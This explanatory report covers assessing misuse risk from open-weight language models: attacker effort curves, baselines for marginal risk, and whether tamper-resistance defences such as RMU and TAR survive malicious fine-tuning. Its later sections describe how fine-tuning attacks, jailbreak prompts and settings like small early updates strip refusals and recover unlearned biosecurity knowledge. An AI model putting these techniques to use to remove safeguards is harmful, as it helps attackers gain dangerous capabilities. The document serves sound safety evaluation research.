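Fine-tuning was a poor use of only eight processor-hours. Collecting the examples, training on them and testing the result took 7.1 of those hours, which left enough for at most three more tries. Training for ten passes through the examples instead of five improved the model's first-try score on the practice challenges but made it do worse over many tries, because its attempts had become too alike. An assessor who picks the version with the best first-try score could therefore pick the wrong one for an attacker who makes many tries.

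Training would take a smaller share of the total compute if there were more targets. Wei and colleagues distinguish compute spent on improving the agent beforehand from compute spent on each task. An attacker needs to train the agent only once, and others can download the result for free, but every new target needs its own attempts. With 3,600 challenges instead of 36, the same 7.1 hours of training would be a trivial part of the total.

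### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a task on each try, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In an invented example, one model has a 5.15% chance of solving any task on a single attempt. A second model has a 10% chance on half the tasks and 0.3% on the other half, which also averages 5.15%. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model should solve at least once.

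| Tries per task | 1 | 12 | 27 | 231 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, all tasks | 5.15 | 47 | 76 | 100 |
| Second model, easier half | 10 | 72 | 94 | 100 |
| Second model, harder half | 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 50 |
| Second model, all tasks | 5.15 | 38 | 51 | 75 |

A test with one try per task would give the two models the same score, but the first passes 75% after 27 tries and the second needs about 231. The second model's curve flattens because it soon solves the easy tasks, and nearly all the remaining tries are then spent on tasks it can hardly do.

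OpenAI's 367-try estimate for gpt-oss comes from a variant of this formula. Wallace and colleagues replaced k with k^α because repeated tries tend to fail in the same way. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 tries would count as only ten independent ones. They fitted p and α to the model's results on the professional challenges and extended the curve until it reached 75%.

They rightly call this a naive estimate. Its 367 tries are about thirty times the 12 behind OpenAI's main scores, so the result depends heavily on the formula. Because the formula eventually reaches 100%, it also assumes that the model can solve every challenge given enough tries. If gpt-oss could never solve a third of the challenges, no number of tries would get it to 75%. α may also partly reflect a mix of easy and hard challenges, since the curve in the invented example flattens even though its tries are independent.

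The number also doesn't measure what most attackers want. An attacker who has to solve one particular task from the harder half of the example, as a spy with one target might, would need 462 tries for a 75% chance of success. An attacker who will settle for any success, as a criminal looking for any vulnerable company might, could try 27 randomly chosen tasks once each and have a 76% chance of solving at least one.

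Hundreds of attempts can be cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 per run on hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). At that price, 367 attempts would cost $3,670, less than 0.4% of a seven-figure budget.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that work. In the invented example, at $10 a try, a success costs $100 on the easier tasks and about $3,300 on the harder ones. The cost per success is high for very short runs, because almost none of them work, and rises again for very long ones, because the model keeps going after a fatal mistake. AISI found this pattern on difficult challenges and suggests using the low point in between to choose a budget. But some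 attackers will pay more per success than they need to, so that budget doesn't show the worst case.

### Knowing when a try has worked

The formula counts a task as solved if any try succeeds, so it only describes an attacker who can tell which try succeeded. This is usually easy in hacking, because the attacker can see whether they got into the system. But a novice with 50 different answers to a virology question may have the right one without knowing which it is.

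McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how much this feedback helps. They let closed models submit answers repeatedly and, in half of the runs, told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, further submissions added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. Even the lower figure overstates the gain, because a question counted as solved if any submission was right. Feedback made a smaller difference on one software benchmark and no significant difference on the other three.

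On a multiple-choice test, an attacker without feedback could ask the model the same question many times and take the most common answer. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss on the company's Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting test. The score stayed flat as the number of votes grew, and they concluded that voting was not an effective way to improve the model's performance.

Voting helps only when the right answer is the one the model gives most often. Suppose a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time. With enough votes, the right answer nearly always wins. If the model picks one wrong option 45% of the time and the right one 40%, adding votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win. If average accuracy stays flat as votes are added, it could mean that the model gives nearly the same answer each time it is asked a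 question, or that gains on some questions cancel out losses on others.

The flat result is therefore weak evidence about an attacker with a laboratory, who could test several of the model's suggestions and keep the one that works. But each test takes materials and days of work, so 367 tries would be much harder to make in a laboratory than on a computer.

### Attackers who can't afford to fail

Wallace and colleagues think hundreds of attempts could be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working in a sandbox. For example, an attacker searching open-source code for flaws can download the code and retry in private. Wallace and colleagues expect the number of attempts to deter attackers who must avoid detection on a live system, because failures there leave traces.

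Suppose each try has a 5.15% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting the defenders and ending the attack. The attacker's overall chance of success is then at most 0.0515 / (0.0515 + 0.9485 × 0.1), or about 35%, however many tries the budget allows. Without the risk of detection, 27 tries would give a 76% chance.

Wei and colleagues draw separate curves for targets that the attacker can reset and targets that allow only one chance, such as a login page that locks the account. For the second kind, they count only first-try success. Letting the agent run for 40 rounds instead of 20 improved first-try success and took 2.5 processor-hours, but going up to 80 added nothing. Training looks more attractive when the attacker has only one chance, since it can improve the first try.

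This division is not entirely strict, because an attacker can study a live system, build a copy and practise on it until something works. The defenders then don't see many of the failed attempts. How much those attempts help the attacker depends on how closely the copy matches the live system.

### What a plateau does and doesn't prove

Attackers can also spend money on longer attempts. AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens allowed, so each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as ones the models couldn't solve.

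The token limit can have a large effect on headline results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures hacking tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and estimates the longest task a leading model can complete with 80% reliability. Increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly two hours to fourteen. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first.

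If a model's score is still rising when a test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on its capability. McFadyen and colleagues count a score as levelled off when it grows by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, none of the ten models they examined on short hacking tasks had levelled off at 50 million tokens. On a test of medical conversations, all six models levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

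A plateau shows only that more of one kind of effort, with one set-up, stopped helping over the range tested, so the model may not have reached its limit. On the same medical test, letting models submit further answers raised the share of good results by 14 points, most of it within three submissions, while a much larger token budget made almost no difference. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, some longer runs failed because the agent kept repeating the same command. A better scaffold might fix that without improving the model itself.

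Not all capability curves rise smoothly. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. Anyone who counted only complete attacks below that budget would have recorded zero every time and might have concluded that more effort was pointless. OpenAI's cyber ranges have the same weakness because their scoring is all-or-nothing. Counting completed steps helps, as AISI does for The Last Ones.

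The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI says it can't tell from this result whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation going. The difference matters for a worst-case estimate because an attacker might use a scaffold to compensate for trouble with long operations, but would have to train the model or find a human expert to compensate for missing hacking skill.

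A low token budget distorts comparisons between models less. When AISI raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models. But AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so comparisons made at a low budget won't always hold at a higher one.

### The curve moves after release

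The cost of running an open-weight model can change after release, even though its weights stay the same. In an illustration from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That budget is 25 times larger, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds roughly five percentage points. At that rate, if the price of running the model halves, an attacker with the same money gains about five points without learning anything new.

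Prices can fall much faster than that when new models arrive. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on AISI's short tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI used advertised prices to put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range would cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far than Opus 4.5.

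Better tools also increase the capability an attacker can reach with the same resources. A scaffold built for a newer model may also work with an old one. Public datasets and training environments can replace work an attacker would otherwise have to do, and stronger models can write training examples that didn't exist when the assessors ran their tests. OpenAI used o3 to create some of gpt-oss's biology training data, and a year later an attacker could use a downloadable model instead. The cost of expert work may therefore fall along with the cost of compute.

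Assessors can observe some of this growth. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the scores that current training methods can reach for a given amount of pre-training. An assessor could do something similar for a single release by testing the best modified versions that other people publish and checking whether the top score keeps rising. This would work for coding or general science, but it would miss whatever malicious users don't share.

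### Reporting a range of budgets

Wei and colleagues want assessors to raise the number of tries and the length of each run until the score stops improving, and to show that it has. That is good advice for finding the maximum score, but scores at low budgets are also useful. McFadyen and colleagues point out that these indicate what people with few resources could do, and there are many more such people.

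An assessor might therefore report scores for three levels of attack, such as $100 of attempts with a ready-made helpful-only model, $10,000 of fine-tuning on public data, and $1 million of domain training with a custom scaffold. Each score should come with success rates for one try and for many, and with results for individual tasks, because an average can hide the difference between the two models in the invented example. The budget should also separate one-time costs from the cost of each new target.

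Assessors can measure how capability grows with training by saving copies of the model during one long run and testing each, without starting a new run for every budget. OpenAI did this and plotted gpt-oss's biology scores against training steps. The clearest rise it describes is on Gryphon Free Response, but most of that curve shows the model refusing less. Because the plot uses steps rather than dollars, it is also hard to tell which attackers could afford which score. A copy saved halfway through may also be slightly worse than a model from a run planned for half the budget.

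The last point costs the most to measure, so assessors will be tempted to extrapolate to it from the first two. AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs. Such forecasts are reasonable where the curve has risen steadily over several doublings of the budget. They are much riskier for long attacks, where a model may achieve nothing until the budget passes some threshold, so the assessor probably has to pay for the long runs in those cases.

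## What should a fine-tuned model's score be compared with?

An attacker effort curve describes only one model, but a developer deciding whether to publish that model's weights also needs to know what attackers can already get elsewhere. Suppose a candidate model scores 62% on a biology test after malicious fine-tuning. The table compares that score with six invented baseline scores.

| Baseline | Score | Candidate's lead | Question it answers |
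|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate before fine-tuning | 50 | 12 | How much did the modification add? |
| A rival open-weight model as released | 55 | 7 | Is the modified candidate better than what people can download and use unchanged? |
| The same rival after equal treatment | 60 | 2 | What would an attacker gain by switching to the candidate? |
| A closed model without refusals | 68 | −6 | How far is the candidate behind a strong closed model? |
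| Human experts | 65 | −3 | Does the candidate match a specialist on this test? |
| Non-experts with only a search engine | 30 | 32 | How does the candidate compare with what people could find without AI? |

The added capability is 2 points if the assessors fine-tuned the rival and 7 if they didn't. The 2-point figure is the better estimate of what the release gives an attacker, because an attacker willing to fine-tune the candidate could fine-tune the rival instead.

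The 12-point gain over the unmodified candidate mostly measures the effect of the assessors' fine-tuning. It is weak evidence about whether the release matters, because the candidate scored 5 points below the rival before fine-tuning.

A model can match an expert's score and still fall below OpenAI's High level in biology, because a novice may be unable to carry out advice that an expert would find excellent. Every model OpenAI tested on a set of 350 virology questions beat the human average of 40%, including o3, which the company had judged to be below High. The 32-point lead over people with a search engine doesn't measure how much the model would help them, because it took the test alone. To measure that, researchers would have to give one group a search engine and another both a search engine and the model, then compare the two groups.

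### The case for marginal risk

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) argues that marginal risk (what a release adds) is generally easier to measure than absolute risk (the total), because catastrophes are too rare to provide good evidence about their absolute probability.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that assessors should judge open weights by their marginal risk. They thought researchers were using different baselines, so two groups could seem to disagree when both were right. One group would show that an open-weight model gives accurate information about pandemic pathogens, and another would reply that the same information is on the internet.

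Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the added risk from open-weight models. An assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open-weight models, and describes the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of those six studies was enough to show an added risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

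The method can strengthen or weaken the case for release. For fake sexual images of real people, Kapoor and colleagues found a clear marginal risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but someone with no editing skill could use an open image model that had been fine-tuned to depict a particular person. For automated searches for software flaws, they found a low marginal risk, partly because defenders could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems.

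That second finding dates from February 2024 and wouldn't hold for GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits. The paper predicted that marginal risk would change as models improved, so this is stronger evidence against the 2024 finding than against the paper's method.

The approach spread quickly, and by January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness.

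Even a well-measured lead in points doesn't show how much a model increases risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favors measuring marginal risk for dangers that already exist without AI, but in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore first estimates how likely an attack is without any language model, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice, and then adds the model's effect. A worst-case fine-tuning test provides evidence only for the model's effect.

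### Five small steps

Suppose developers agree that a release is acceptable if it adds fewer than 5 points to the best score attackers can get from existing open-weight models. The best existing model scores 60 after fine-tuning. Over the next two years, five new models score 63, 66, 69, 72 and 75 after the same fine-tuning. Each passes because it adds only 3 points to the previous best, but together they add 15 and give attackers a model that scores 10 points above the experts in the table.

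*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces this problem to the choice between two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is fixed, for example at the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it can rise with each release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls justifying new open-weight releases by comparing them with earlier ones a "slippery slope". It accepts that comparisons with other models can be useful, but not on their own. Wallace and colleagues give much the same warning in their study of gpt-oss.

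Some critics reject the whole idea of marginal risk. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* imagines a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. The post argues that other people's risks are a bad excuse for adding one's own. One commenter suggests that with three to ten leading AI developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least a tenth of the total. Another disputes this with an example in which three developers each run an independent 80% risk of disaster. The total risk is then 99.2%, and removing one developer only lowers it to 96%, so each developer could claim a marginal risk of about 3 percentage points while running an 80% risk.

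However, the laboratory is an imperfect analogy for misuse of open weights. Accidents at separate laboratories add up, but an attacker with two equally good models isn't twice as dangerous. If the model scoring 72 is already public, withholding the one scoring 75 denies attackers 3 points. Withholding an equivalent of a public model would deny them almost nothing, and honest users would still lose whatever made the new model attractive. Williams and colleagues note two exceptions: people can combine models with different strengths to do more harm than with either alone, and accidental harms probably grow with the number of users.

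Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide for one developer making one decision if that decision doesn't influence anyone else's, which is doubtful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies also count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. At least six of the thirteen companies whose safety policies Williams and colleagues reviewed refer to competitors' models in some way.

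Regulators and others concerned with absolute risk also need the fixed baseline. Reporting both would take little extra work for open-weight models, because the old weights are still available and assessors can run them on each new test. Closed models are less suitable as a fixed baseline because companies regularly retire them. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers don't currently use a common baseline, which makes a gradual rise in absolute risk easier to miss.

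### What OpenAI's comparison leaves out

OpenAI's High level is a pre-AI baseline because it excludes help available from the tools of 2021, and its comparison with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking is post-AI. Wallace and colleagues say they gave the post-AI comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little once the weights are out. The same reasoning could equally support giving the pre-AI baseline more weight, since a developer that can't withdraw a model has more reason to worry about how dangerous it is in itself. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter capability thresholds for open-weight models partly for this reason.

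OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the rival models, and in its own tests it gave them no browser. It did use jailbreak prompts to get past their refusals, so refusals didn't lower their scores. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimate the rivals' worst-case capabilities, which means they overstate what gpt-oss adds.

SecureBio's four tests give a rough measure of the error from comparing against a rival without a browser. Perplexity Deep Research stood in for R1 with browsing. In scores transcribed from the charts, the fine-tuned gpt-oss led plain R1 by an average of 8 points. Wallace and colleagues put its average lead over R1 with browsing at about 3 to 5 points, though the lead looks smaller in the charts. Giving R1 a browser therefore seems to remove roughly half of the lead, or more. However, Perplexity Deep Research may differ from plain R1 in more than browsing,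 and OpenAI says the browsing set-up made the comparison less certain.

Assessors can also treat the models equally by modifying the candidate less. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the fully modified gpt-oss scored on average about 2 points above the best rival for each test, while the version with only its refusals removed scored more than 4 points below. Choosing the best rival separately for each test is fair here, because an attacker can switch models between tasks. But comparing lightly modified models doesn't show which would be most dangerous after heavy modification.

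The unequal treatment favoured gpt-oss, so it would tend to overstate how much the model added, yet OpenAI still found only a small addition. Wallace and colleagues note that a rival that wins despite the disadvantage is probably more capable. A win for gpt-oss is harder to interpret. On TroubleshootingBench, even the original model beat the rivals, but nobody knows how much of the lead would have remained with equal training.

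Equal treatment is also hard to define. A training method that OpenAI developed on its own models may suit gpt-oss better than Kimi K2, so applying it unchanged to both could favour gpt-oss. Kimi K2 also has about nine times as many weights, so the same number of training steps would cost more. An attacker with a fixed budget wants the best result for the money, so assessors who want to imitate that attacker should give each model the same budget and look for the method that suits it. That multiplies the work by the number of rivals, which is presumably why Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to do it. Fine-tuning only the strongest rival would be a sensible compromise.

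### o3 as the ceiling

The closed baseline in biology was o3 with its refusals removed. Wallace and colleagues used it to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. This choice makes gpt-oss look less dangerous by comparison, because real users of o3 face refusals, and OpenAI can monitor them and ban their accounts. Most would get less from o3 than its test score suggests, so a downloadable model with no refusals adds more to what they can do than the comparison shows. How much more depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues say assessors should examine those safeguards instead of assuming that closed models are safe.

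OpenAI also used the comparison with o3 to argue about absolute risk. It had judged o3 to be below High, and gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, so gpt-oss should be below High too. The argument depends on whether OpenAI was right about o3 and whether the tests cover the abilities that matter.

By then o3 was no longer OpenAI's most worrying model in biology, since the company had treated ChatGPT agent as High a few weeks earlier, in July 2025. But o3 was still the better comparison because it was below the High threshold, so a lower score than o3's is evidence that a fine-tuned model is below the threshold too. A model could score lower than ChatGPT agent and still be High.

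Comparing a fine-tuned model only with o3 doesn't show how far it is from the level of capability that OpenAI treats as dangerous. Suppose o3 scores 40 on a test and the fine-tuned model scores in the thirties. If ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treats as having reached that level, scores 42, the fine-tuned model is close to it, and slightly better fine-tuning might take it there. If ChatGPT agent scores 60, there is much more room for error. Including both o3 and ChatGPT agent in the comparison would have let readers judge the gap.

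The choice mattered less in cybersecurity, where neither model was near the High threshold. The team used the ordinary version of o3 there because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

### When a difference is too small to measure

Two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Suppose the candidate's 62 and the unmodified rival's 55 each have a margin of error of 4 points. Their intervals, 58 to 66 and 51 to 59, overlap. But if the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The interval for the 7-point lead therefore runs from 1.3 to 12.7 points, which excludes zero.

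The candidate leads the treated rival by 2 points, give or take 5.7. An assessor could truthfully report no significant difference, although the candidate might be almost 8 points better. Because nobody can reverse the release, the upper end of that range matters more than whether the range includes zero. This much noise also worsens the problem of the five small steps, because each 3-point increase would count as no significant difference.

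Longer tests make it easier to tell two models' scores apart, but precision improves slowly as questions are added. If every question is an independent trial, distinguishing 62% from 60% takes about 4,600 questions for each model. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, since some questions are hard for every model, but 108 would still be too few unless the two models answered almost exactly the same questions correctly.

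Published margins of error can also leave out part of the uncertainty. For the hacking challenges, Wallace and colleagues repeatedly resampled the model's attempts at each challenge. This captures random variation between attempts, but not the chance that a different set of challenges would have favoured a different model. They label the results 95% intervals, but according to a footnote they used the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would make them 90% intervals and slightly too narrow.

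Contamination biases a comparison when it affects one model more than the other. If the baseline model was trained on the answers or can look them up, its score will be too high, and the fine-tuned model will appear to add less capability than it does. This is more dangerous than contamination in the fine-tuned model, because it makes a release look safer. OpenAI reran o3 on ProtocolQA with certain websites blocked so that its score would be comparable.

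A test can't distinguish between models if it is too easy or too hard for them. OpenAI stopped reporting results on its high-school hacking challenges because they had become too easy to be informative. Its tests on simulated networks were too hard to distinguish gpt-oss from o3, since both scored zero without help.

### Baselines with an expiry date

SecureBio finished testing gpt-oss before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, so it used R1 for comparison, and OpenAI tested the newer models itself. On the Tacit Knowledge test, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 7 points higher than R1 but only about 1 point higher than Kimi K2.

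The delay made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was by the time of release. It also shows that a developer can reduce a model's marginal risk by waiting for a competitor to release something similar, which is awkward because the model itself remains just as dangerous.

Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whenever the training data, tools or form of release change materially. A strong new rival model is also a good reason to update the comparison, and the developer would only have to fine-tune the rival, not its own model again. If the rival appears in the last week before a launch, the developer might have time to remove its refusals but probably not to give it full domain training. The newest and most relevant baseline is therefore the one most likely to get less fine-tuning than the developer's own model.

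## Can safeguards built into the weights survive fine-tuning?

If a fine-tuned model adds too much to what attackers already have, its developer can keep the weights private or build in a safeguard that attackers can't easily train away. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can undo ordinary refusals, so researchers have looked for ways to increase tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard in the weights survives deliberate attempts to remove it. They have tried making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, training it against simulated attacks, and filtering dangerous material out of its pre-training data.

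### Unlearning

Most of this research relies on WMDP, the multiple-choice test from the safety-gap experiments, which covers biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. A model that lacks the expert knowledge tested by WMDP should also lack the hazardous knowledge. Unlearning therefore aims to lower the WMDP score to about 25%, the score expected from random guessing, without lowering scores in other subjects.

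The WMDP paper also proposed an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It uses a "forget set" of text on dangerous topics and a "retain set" of harmless text. Further training pushes the model's internal signals towards random noise when it processes the forget set, while preserving its performance on the retain set. When someone then asks about a pathogen, the later layers of the network receive little useful information.

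RMU seems to work until someone fine-tunes the model. On a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, it cut the biosecurity score from 70.5% to 31.2% and lowered scores in other subjects by only 1.5 points. After a range of fine-tuning attacks, the biosecurity score averaged 64.9%, so the attacks reversed about 86% of the drop.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, ran those attacks and proposed a method to prevent the recovery, called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It starts with a model that already has some safeguard, such as unlearning, and repeats three steps:

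1. Copy the model and attack the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning. A step is one small update of the weights.
2. Measure how well the attacked copy handles dangerous text, and work out which change to its weights would make it worse.
3. Apply that change to the original model, along with a correction that protects its harmless abilities.

The training objective is to find the weights θ that minimise

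λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

- attack(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over attacks drawn from a training collection.
- D_TR is dangerous text. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked model still handles that text badly.
- D_retain is harmless text. L_retain is low when the model has kept its harmless abilities.
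- λ_TR and λ_retain set the importance of each goal. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues weighted tamper resistance four times as heavily as harmless abilities.

The retain loss also has two parts:

L_retain = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²]

The passage x is harmless text, and L_LM is the usual error in predicting its next word fragment. The model's internal signals when it processes x are h_θ(x), and θ₀ denotes the weights before this stage of training. The squared term penalises changes in these signals from those produced with θ₀.

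The choice of L_TR matters a lot. When L_TR was designed to maximise the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell back. For weapons knowledge, L_TR was instead negative entropy, which is lowest when the model is most uncertain about the next word. If an attacked model gives four possible next words a 25% chance each, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one word 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Minimising negative entropy pushes the attacked model towards the first case. By the end of training, entropy stayed high throughout the 64-step attacks.

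Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Scores in the table are percentages.

| Field and safeguard | Other subjects, before attack | WMDP, before attack | WMDP, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, none | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biosecurity, RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biosecurity, TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security, none | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
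| Chemical security, RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Chemical security, TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity, none | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR kept the chemical and cybersecurity scores close to guessing, but it lowered scores in other subjects by an average of 10.6 points, compared with about one point for RMU. A version meant to protect refusals did less well, with jailbreaks succeeding 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The team also acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against partial fine-tuning and against some training settings it hadn't been trained against.

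### What happened when outsiders repeated the attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and a related defence, RepNoise. Qi had led the 2023 experiments on how easily fine-tuning removes refusals.

Qi and colleagues began by running three of the published attacks on TAR with its developers' code. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of a training run. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. In the repeats, the most successful run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the score of the undefended model. RepNoise had a similar weakness. Its developers' code kept the training examples in a fixed order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the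 most harmful of five runs was, in some set-ups, almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack.

TAR made some attacks harder. It seems to have done this largely by making the first few fine-tuning updates so large that they damaged the model. Attacks that kept those early updates small avoided the damage and consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. Switching from the developers' custom training software to a widely used public package also made the attacks more reliable.

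The testing method could also hide knowledge. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% when the testers looked only at which answer letter it rated most probable. When they put the same questions in Llama's normal chat format and read the whole answer, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. The higher score may not reflect hidden knowledge, because *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest option on WMDP's biology questions gets 46%. The scores above 60% after fine-tuning are harder to explain this way. A second version of TAR fixed the chat-format weakness but was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

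Averaging across attacks also made TAR look more durable than it was. The version of the TAR study that Qi and colleagues examined used 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used partial fine-tuning, which both teams found could break the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model scoring 25% and two raise its score to 65%. The average is 27.9%, which looks like a successful defence, but an attacker would use one of the two attacks that work.

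Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that even defences designed to resist tampering "can be easily undone". According to *Deep Ignorance*, Che and colleagues found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable in unrelated areas. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal signals on harmful text, held up best in their tests. They released 64 models so that other researchers could study why some methods suppress an ability more durably than others.

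### The 2026 benchmark

By 2026, developers often reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best ones resisted only several hundred. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attribute this finding to Casper and colleagues and set out to test all defences the same way.

They attacked 21 open-weight models, most with eight billion weights or fewer, in nine ways. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search would favour broken models. One Qwen model's general score fell from 59% to 18% while its answers still looked harmful, and such a model would probably be little use to an attacker.

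Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, based on how far an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of the 21 models were versions of the same Llama 3 model with added defences. The undefended version reached 0.88. One of the defences, TAR, lowered that by 0.12. However, the model with TAR had a general score of only about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About eight percentage points of that loss came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

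Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Two defences cut Llama's general score from around 40% to below 10%, yet harmfulness after malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70.

The defences did better against a weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. With carefully chosen settings, one defence reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The same approach barely helped against a full-strength attack, where every defended model still scored at least 0.82. Such a defence might protect an honest company whose training data contains a little harmful material, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who chooses the data.

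In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 after partial fine-tuning on 64 examples. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, another paper from 2026, reports that simple attacks can work against such defenses.

Like the grading in the 2023 experiments, the harmfulness score doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. TamperBench also didn't test models that had never seen the dangerous material.

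### Keeping the material out of pre-training

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without certain biology documents. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens.

The researchers compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier then screened the rest for documents harmless enough to keep. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged, which was 8% to 9% of the total. This removed a lot of harmless biology, but the models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

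To make guessing less useful, the researchers dropped the WMDP biology questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second test that measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the other options. The filtered models scored at about chance on this test.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pre-training. Attacks on the models' internal signals raised their multiple-choice scores but had little success on the second test. The researchers suspect that those attacks taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than biology.

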